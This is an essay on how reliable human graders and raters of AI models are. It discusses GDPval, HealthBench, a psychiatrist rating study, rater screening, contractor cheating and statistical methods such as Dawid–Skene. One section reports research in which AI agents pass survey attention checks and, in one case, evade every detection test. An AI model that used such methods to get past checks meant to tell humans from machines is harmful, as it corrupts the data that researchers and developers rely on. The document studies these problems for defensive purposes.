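OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Task writers needed at least four years' experience and a strong CV, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. They averaged 14 years of experience, and fewer than one in ten applicants contributed to the full set of tasks.

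OpenAI chose reviewers for the tasks mainly from people who had written good tasks. That is a practical way to find candidates, but it uses skill at producing work as a stand-in for skill at judging it. OpenAI also trained the reviewers and checked samples of what they approved.

The team recruited additional professionals from each occupation to grade the AI models, but describes their screening in less detail. Each grader read the request and its reference files, ranked unlabelled work by AI models and a human professional, and justified the ranking. A comparison took over an hour on average. The graders may sometimes have guessed which model's work they were reading, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

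Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂:

agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

A pair of graders scores 1 if they make the same choice, 0 if they make opposite choices, and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. On this measure, agreement was 70.8% between human graders and 65.7% between human graders and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

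Both figures overstate how well the graders agree because the measure doesn't correct for chance. A grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% with anyone. If graders chose each side 45% of the time at random and declared ties on the other 10%, they would agree 50.5% of the time. From that baseline, human graders achieved about 41% of the possible agreement beyond chance, and the automated grader about 31%. The five-point gap between the original figures is about a quarter of the human graders' agreement beyond chance. Weighted kappa is designed for ordered scores like these, although Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and similar statistics are less directly applicable to them.

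Low agreement doesn't prove that the graders lacked skill, because two professionals can reasonably prefer different versions of a sales presentation, one for its analysis and the other for its layout. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so it may fall as models improve.

What graders judge can matter more than who they are. *MKA* (2026), another test of AI on professional tasks, uses the same kind of agreement measure, and its human raters agreed 99.8% of the time. They checked things like computed values and required fields, which were either right or wrong. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of AI programmers, two software engineers agreed on 85% of rubric criteria. That figure comes from only five tasks, and both engineers saw the AI graders' verdict whenever those graders were unanimous, which could have pushed them towards the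 same answer.

### Doctors in HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests AI models on conversations about health. According to the National Law Review, 262 physicians from 26 specialties, who have practised in 60 countries between them, helped to define its criteria, write its rubrics and validate the results. GPT-4.1 does the routine grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's judgements matched those of doctors about as well as doctors' judgements matched one another.

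That comparison depends on how often doctors agree with each other. The HealthBench team reported agreement of 55% to 75%. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the doctors. Each judgement recorded whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The doctors marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two doctors marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

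A few unusually strict or lenient doctors don't explain the disagreement. Differences in how readily individual doctors accepted replies accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. This analysis doesn't show that the doctors were equally good raters, because one who judged carelessly but accepted 77% of replies would look normal in it. A developer would need independently established answers to identify that doctor.

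Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where there was none. A developer may therefore get more agreement by adding a patient's age and medication to a prompt than by giving doctors a harder exam. The improvement would probably be limited, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

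OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. At least three physicians adjudicated every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that answers doctors wrote with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4, working inside a product for clinicians, scored 59.0.

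The doctors' low score suggests that solving a task can be very different from judging it. When doctors describe an ideal answer, they may list points they would leave out of a note to a colleague, so someone could write mediocre answers by this standard and still grade well. Conversely, an excellent clinician may see at once what a patient needs but grade poorly because they don't check a long reply line by line.

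*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had pairs of doctors grade an AI's replies and review the grading criteria for mistakes. The doctors agreed on 75.6% of criteria when grading replies, with a kappa of 0.51. They agreed on 93.7% when reviewing the criteria, but mostly because both approved nearly all of them. At least one doctor objected to 65 of the 1,020 criteria, and the published percentages imply that the two gave the same verdict on only about one of those 65. Either each doctor missed errors that the other caught, or many of the objections were matters of taste. In both cases, approval from one qualified reviewer would have been weak evidence that a criterion was sound.

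### Three psychiatrists and their standards

Mental health is a harder test of professional agreement because a good reply depends on tone and risk as well as facts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 90 replies each, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each reply.

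They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, which produced 8,640 scores. The researchers measured reliability mainly with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. They counted anything below 0.40 as poor.

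| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
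| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The psychiatrists rated even correctness, which meant conformity with clinical evidence, no more reliably than empathy. They also differed more over replies about suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.598 points) than over replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (0.461). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed category, although the deviation was slightly higher, at 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

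In later interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed that a reply suited to one cultural community might be completely wrong for another.

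They disagreed most directly about boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave high scores only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. Both views are defensible, and averaging their scores to a 3 would represent neither.

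The psychiatrists may have had a negative alpha for boundaries because they used different parts of the scale. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be negative even though neither had ranked the replies. This explanation is simpler than that of Jafari and colleagues, who take the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. They also point out that psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A had scored 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so C's scores hardly depended on A's.

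A developer can't recover much information from such scores by adjusting for harshness, because C barely distinguished between replies. Splitting the question would work better. Raters could first record whether the reply says it comes from an AI, and the psychiatrists would probably agree on that. The developer could then decide separately and openly whether to require this reminder.

Some of the disagreement may have come more from how the psychiatrists used the scales than from their clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist B's scores for empathy and for boundaries correlated at 0.90, as if one general impression had determined both, while Psychiatrist C's correlated at 0.05. Across the group, scores for the likelihood and the severity of harm correlated at 0.91, although a harm can be severe but very unlikely. The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently. In its description of the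 method, 5 is the best score, but in its results, 5 means the most harm. If 5 was best, Psychiatrist C rated the replies safer than the others did, and the paper is wrong to describe C as the strictest judge throughout.

The researchers deliberately chose three psychiatrists who differed in specialty and theoretical outlook, though all had trained in the United States. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study didn't measure how consistent their ratings were over time. Because the interviews came after the ratings, the psychiatrists may have given their choices a neater rationale than they had at the time. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication. The study shows that certification and a joint practice session don't guarantee a shared standard, but the panel was too small to estimate how often psychiatrists disagree this much.

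A longer practice session would not necessarily help either. Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists might then agree out of conformity, which would hide legitimate differences over values. That is a good reason for caution when a developer wants independent clinical opinions, but it matters less when the developer has already settled on a policy about disclaimers and wants it applied.

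Reliability figures can look even worse when there are very few outputs. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two experts score 21 AI-written analyses of lung-cancer data from 1 to 7 and found an ICC of −0.15 for overall quality, although the experts' scores differed by only 0.67 points on average. The researchers explain that a negative ICC can arise in a small sample when the differences between raters outweigh the differences in quality between outputs. The result is weak evidence about experts in general, but it was good reason to distrust the study's main comparison, in which two ways of producing the analyses differed by 0.39 points.

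### Exams, specialties and countries

A domain test can also fail because it differs from the production task. Licensing exams often use multiple-choice questions, which are cheap to mark. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues recall in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) that AI models' high scores on the US medical licensing exam led many people to infer that the models could reason like clinicians. The exam had tested something narrower than work on real cases. For the same reason, it is risky to infer from a human rater's high exam score that they can do the production task well.

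Raters of open-ended work need to notice what an answer leaves out. Patel and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4% of the available marks on business-school cases, but only 49.6% of its answers covered every point in the rubric. The rest lacked something that the instructor's solution contained. A multiple-choice test can't show whether an applicant would notice such a gap, because it lists all the options.

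Results for AI models also suggest that professional knowledge and skill at the work don't always go together. *ORQA* (2026) compares models' scores on factual questions about nine occupations with their success on GDPval's tasks. Models did well on the lawyers' tasks but answered only 42.2% of the legal questions correctly. They answered 82.8% of the nurse practitioner questions correctly but did poorly on that occupation's tasks. People may not show the same pattern, since their knowledge and skill usually develop together, but a developer shouldn't assume that a quiz on legal provisions will identify the best judges of a legal memo.

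A medical licence also covers specialties that its holder may not practise. A dermatologist, for example, may not have treated a heart attack for 20 years. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that HealthBench's doctors agreed more when they judged cases in their own specialty. This is weak evidence that specialty doesn't matter, because the researchers measured agreement rather than correctness. They also had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had graded, which an AI model had sorted by specialty.

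Professional knowledge also depends on the country. A patient in Japan should call 119 in an emergency, and Japanese guidelines classify blood pressure differently from American ones. Hisada and colleagues graded the same AI replies against a plain translation of HealthBench's criteria and against a version their doctors had adapted. On the criteria the doctors had changed, 17.7% of verdicts differed, compared with 7.3% when the team repeated the grading with the same criteria. A doctor who knew only the foreign rules could make the same errors as a grader using the translated criteria, although the study didn't test this. The overall ranking of 18 models changed much less, so a developer who checked only the ranking could miss the problem. A lawyer who is fluent in German but qualified in New York would have similar difficulty with a question about German tenancy law.

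Developers can avoid some of these errors by letting raters decline questions they aren't equipped to judge. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that Google had withdrawn this option from contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rated its Gemini models. Their old guidelines told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who could previously skip a niche question about cardiology.

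The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip prompts that were missing much of their information or contained harmful material that required special consent. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified.

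Google told Engadget that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help to measure how well its systems work. Raters can judge whether a table is readable without a medical degree. But Google could still misjudge its systems if the ratings mixed informed judgements with guesses. To separate the two, someone would have to read the contractors' notes and discard their verdicts on accuracy.

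Even then, the separation may be incomplete. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' impressions of one quality affected their judgement of another, so a contractor who can't follow the cardiology may rate a reply as more helpful because it sounds confident. It would be safer to show the contractor only the questions about format and send the medical content to a cardiologist.

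## Cheating, fatigue and checks after the test

Suppose a rater gets nine out of ten on a screening test, and two months later checkers find that only 70% of the rater's production choices are right. Some of the drop may be luck. In the earlier ten-item example with a pass mark of eight, the people admitted scored 89% on average, but their true accuracy was 81%. A developer should therefore expect production accuracy about eight points below the test scores, even if everyone is honest and works as hard as before.

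A larger drop needs another explanation. The score may never have measured the rater's ability, for example because someone else took the test. The score may have been accurate, but the rater may now be working less carefully. Or the developer may have changed the instructions since the test.

| What happened | What the test score measured | How a developer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The rater had seen the answers | Memory | Retest with fresh items |
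| Someone else took the test | Another person's ability | Supervised retest |
| The rater used an AI model on the test | The model's ability, at least partly | Supervised retest |
| The rater stopped trying, or now uses an AI model | The rater's ability | Hidden check items |
| The rater gets tired | The rater's ability when fresh | Check results by hours worked |
| The developer changed the rules | Ability to apply the old rules | New test items |

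When a rater who scored 90% on the screening test later does poor work, a supervised retest can help show whether the score was false or the rater's conduct changed. If the rater scores 90% again, they can do the work but aren't doing it, so the developer should look at pay, workload and monitoring. If they score 60%, the first score was probably false or very lucky, and closer monitoring won't teach them the skill.

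### Leaked answers, coaching and borrowed accounts

A partial leak can badly weaken a short test. If applicants memorise the answers to four of the ten items, they need only four of the other six to pass. A guesser's chance of passing rises from 5% to 34%, and a mediocre rater with 70% accuracy goes from a 38% chance to 74%. If every applicant had the four answers, strong raters would make up 40% of the team instead of 58%.

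Coaching makes a score misleading when it teaches the applicant about the test but not the job. Learning to check dates and sources will probably make an applicant a better rater. But an applicant who has heard that the answer key usually favours the longer answer may go on to favour long answers in production. A developer can guard against this by including items on which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

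Borrowed accounts are harder to deal with because the score is genuine but someone else earned it. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how the researcher Leib Litman found Facebook posts by people buying and selling Amazon Mechanical Turk worker identification numbers. Litman also found networks where people traded advice on getting into paid surveys. A buyer gets the account's approval record, and presumably any qualifications its first owner earned. In Litman's experience, apparent bots are often people in other countries who speak little English. An identity check at sign-up would miss a later sale, so a developer would need to repeat the check during production.

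### AI agents and attention checks

Attention checks, such as the highlighted instruction in the summarisation study, catch people who click without reading. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether they also stop an AI agent, a program that completes a survey by itself. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts (300 at each of 20 different checks), a pass rate of 99.8%. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, which is now well behind the best models.

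Passing an attention check therefore no longer shows that a person read the question. The same is probably true of many short screening tests for raters, because an AI model is most likely to get an item right when one answer is clearly better.

The result shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many people use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood's work overstates the danger, because passing isolated checks is easier than lasting undetected on a survey company's panel. One member of that team works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

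*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) has since provided better measurements. It tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. The five tests that worked well looked for signs of a machine, such as unusually uniform typing, and did not depend on the AI making mistakes. Some of the others were useless because more than 16% of the verified humans failed them, a problem a developer could miss without first trying the tests on real people.

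The researchers then surveyed people on seven platforms and counted those who failed at least one of the five good tests. The failure rate was 2.4% among the verified humans, 6.0% on Prolific (not significantly higher) and 41.0% in a sample from Mechanical Turk. The other five platforms ranged from 8.6% to 19.6%. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text or looking up answers.

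A study funded by Prolific found far less, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The lead researcher, Andrew Gordon, attributed the flagged answers to older scripted bots because they were so poor, whereas chatbots did better than humans on nearly every measure. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detection tool. Both studies found by far the most suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk, the source of much of the older evidence on screening. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

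Low rates of cheating in surveys may not carry over to screening tests. One expert who knew all the detection tests in advance built an agent that nobody caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and participants earned $1. The same expense would be trivial for an applicant to a rating project that pays $50 an hour.

These studies also mostly miss people who do the work themselves but ask a chatbot for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of participants recruited through Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove that they used a chatbot, since some may have wanted a translation or a spelling check. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and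 another finding that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

That team surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed AI-generated answers. The true proportion affected is probably higher, because researchers with more than five years' experience reported it more often (60%) and many others may not have looked. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the team's survey.

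### AI use and sabotage by contractors

Some raters on commercial projects also use AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said that employers had removed contractors for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, the staffing firm that two of the three contractors worked for, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

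Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use. Their written instructions describe AI detectors as unreliable and forbid using them. The reviewers also may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern, including repeated words, punctuation and very fast work, and not to tell the person they suspect which signs they noticed.

Avoiding detectors is defensible, since a rater's comments are often too short to classify with confidence and a falsely accused rater can lose their job. But human reviewers make false accusations too. Suppose 10% of contractors use AI, and reviewers catch 80% of them while wrongly suspecting 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 contractors, reviewers would flag 80 who used AI and 45 who didn't, so 36% of those flagged would be innocent. Because reviewers keep their reasons secret, innocent contractors would also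 find it hard to defend themselves.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either ignored the outputs and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Someone who can reliably find the worst output would probably pass a screening test without cheating, so the problem is conduct rather than ability.

Cox's sources are anonymous, and none could give a rate. One said employers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%. The article establishes that screened contractors have cheated and that employers have removed some of them for it, but it doesn't show how much of the training data is affected.

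### Hidden check items

Hidden check items are production items that the developer already has an answer for. They look like ordinary work, so a rater who doesn't recognise them has no reason to take more care over them. Pollsters use a similar method. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) explains that pollsters usually can't tell whether an answer is true, so they may add trap questions about very unlikely behaviours.

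Luck affects scores on these checks just as it affects test scores. For a rater with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 20 checks and 4 points with 100. A score of 70% on 20 checks is therefore weak evidence that the rater's accuracy has fallen.

A strict cutoff can remove many good raters. Suppose the developer dismisses anyone who scores below 75% on a round of 20 checks. A rater with a true accuracy of 80% has about a 20% chance of falling below the cutoff in one round, and a 66% chance of doing so at least once in five rounds. With a single round of 100 checks, the chance is about 9%. Combining all of a rater's checks is fairer than starting again each month, although old results can hide a recent decline.

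When checks make up 5% of the work, as they did in the project on long research reports, a rater has to judge 2,000 pairs to complete 100 checks. At 10 to 15 minutes per pair, that takes 330 to 500 hours. On slow tasks, a developer may need to check a larger share of the work in the first week, when it knows least about the rater.

Checks are much better at catching people who answer at random than at finding small differences in skill. Someone who guesses has only a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right out of 20. A saboteur who always picks the worse answer would score far below the ten expected from guessing, which would be suspicious because it takes some skill to be wrong that often.

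Raters can still defeat the checks by learning to recognise them. They can spot a repeated item, or an obviously easy pair in a batch of hard ones, and save their effort for the items the developer will mark.

### Fatigue, strain and new instructions

Fatigue may lower accuracy for part of the day without changing the weekly average much. To detect it, a developer can compare check results from the first and last hours of each session, with items in random order so that difficult ones don't collect at the end. One rater's results are rarely enough. If accuracy falls from 85% to 75% and the rater completes 20 checks in each period, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, larger than the fall itself. Pooling the results of 30 raters reduces it to about 2 points, so a developer could detect fatigue across the team long before identifying which raters are affected.

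A sudden drop across the whole team is more likely to come from a change in the rules, like the switch in priorities before InstructGPT's final evaluation. If a developer changes the rules but keeps the old check items, raters who follow the new rules will fail those items, while raters who never read the update will pass. The developer needs to rewrite the affected answers and retest everyone on items that have different answers under the old and new rules.

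Raters' preferences may also shift even while they work carefully. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under prolonged strain, perhaps from reading about suicide or abuse all day, might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. A model trained on their choices would then learn to give such replies. The paper offers a hypothesis and a framework for auditing it, but does not measure the effect. Most of the evidence it cites for strain comes from content moderators, and there is much less about people who compare AI answers.

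The framework includes a simple calculation. If raters make a fraction f of their judgements under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the overall probability is:

new probability = original probability + f × δ

With illustrative values of f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47. The shift is small, but like other shared biases it doesn't average out.

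Raters who share an employer and a workload may also make similar errors, so a large team can provide less independent information than its size suggests. If a team is made up of groups of n people, and judgements within each group correlate at ρ, the team's effective size is its real size divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, but if it were 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 in groups of 200 would be equivalent to about 48 independent raters.

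A developer would use records it may already have for the audit. Timestamps show how long people have been working and when they took breaks, and the prompts show how much distressing material they have seen recently. The developer would look for preferences that change with these measures after allowing for the topic, the model version and any change in the rubric. Stable preferences would count against the hypothesis. Outsiders, who rarely have such records, could instead test whether some finished models are unusually validating on prompts about distress but not on neutral ones. That would be much weaker evidence about raters, because a company might have made its model warmer on purpose.

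### The Dawid–Skene method and shared errors

When there are too few checks, a developer can estimate raters' accuracy from how their judgements compare. The best-known way of doing this is the Dawid–Skene method, which two statisticians, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, published in 1979. Several raters must have judged the same items. The method alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating how often each rater gets them wrong:

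1. Take the majority answer on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses to estimate how often they choose B when A is right, and A when B is right.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one rater's estimated accuracy is 90%, two others' is 60%, and A and B are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. The first rater chooses A and the other two choose B. If A is right, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is right is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, even though most of the raters chose B. MACE, the filter from the summarisation study, uses a similar idea.

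The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, and it can fail badly when they don't. For example, among five raters judging pairs of outputs, three might copy the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, while the other two work honestly and are right 85% of the time. The three copiers always form the majority, so the method's first guess at the truth is the chatbot's answer. The copiers match that answer every time, while the honest raters match it only 64% of the time (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15). The next round gives the copiers even more weight, and nothing changes after that. The developer ends up with the chatbot's answers and misleading evidence for dismissing the two best raters. Hidden checks with independently established answers would show accuracy of about 70% for the copiers and 85% for the honest raters.

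Raters can come to share an AI model's errors without cheating. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions moved their labels towards the model's without making them faster. All of the raters had approval ratings of at least 95%, and the questions testing their understanding used examples on which earlier raters had agreed closely. Such questions could test whether someone understood the categories, but not whether they would resist a bad suggestion on a difficult text.

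Software that detects AI writing can't help when a rater only clicks on A or B. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer collect an AI model's answers to the same items and reward raters only for agreement that those answers can't explain. Scoring compares items to which the model gave the same answer. A rater gains a point for matching a colleague on the same item and loses a point for matching the colleague's answer to a different item.

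Suppose the model prefers A on a set of pairs, and A is really better in 70% of them. Two honest raters with 80% accuracy would match 68% of the time on the same pair but only 53% of the time on different pairs, and the difference gives an average score of 0.15. A copier says A every time, so their answer matches a colleague's just as often on different pairs as on the same one, and their average score is zero even if the colleague is also a copier.

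The method worked better than the alternatives in simulations with mixed groups of honest raters and cheats. It depends on the developer sampling a model similar to the one the cheats use. Catching raters who form their own opinion before combining it with the AI's may still require many checks against known answers. The method also gives no credit for correct judgements that repeat what the model would have said, so it measures what a person adds to the model's answers rather than how often they are right.

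### Removing raters or training them

Removing raters after the work has started can be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 paid crowd workers, which raised the cost from $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable ones. Training people better before they begin might be cheaper.

*Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* (Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, 2015) compared screening with training on Mechanical Turk. Workers estimated how many people were in a photograph, rated how positive a tweet was, or found the word that didn't belong in a list. They were divided into five groups. The first faced no selection, and the second needed 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate. The third had to answer four of five reading questions correctly. The fourth studied worked examples of the task and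 then had to label eight of ten items correctly. The fifth had to pass both the reading questions and the training. Half of the workers in each group could also earn a bonus for matching the majority. The study collected 68,000 labels across this experiment and a second one.

Screening and training both improved the labels, and the bonus added little once either was in place. But the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from training, because the training group also had to pass a test, so people who learned nothing from the examples or gave up never reached the production task. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed to train some people and admit all of them whatever their score.

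The methods also seem to have improved agreement more than correctness. When Mitra and colleagues tested for differences between the groups, the chi-square statistic was 389 with the crowd's most common answer as the standard and 149 with an expert answer as the standard. Both results were highly significant, but the calculation treated labels from the same worker as independent, as in the cattle experiment. For the word lists, the "expert" was the computer program that had inserted the odd word.

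In the second experiment, workers had to pass both the reading test and the training before judging whether tweets were credible. The researchers compared different bonuses and a round in which workers reviewed one another's answers. Workers who were offered a bonus for matching the majority did so most often, but the four conditions did not differ significantly in how well workers' answers matched three librarians' judgements. A developer who pays raters to agree may therefore get more agreement without better ratings.

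Feedback during production has a similar weakness if it only tells raters how often they differ from their colleagues, because a rater who is right to disagree will learn to follow the others. Feedback on hidden checks is safer when the answers rest on established facts and come with an explanation. But explaining the answer reveals that the item was a check, so the developer has to replace it.
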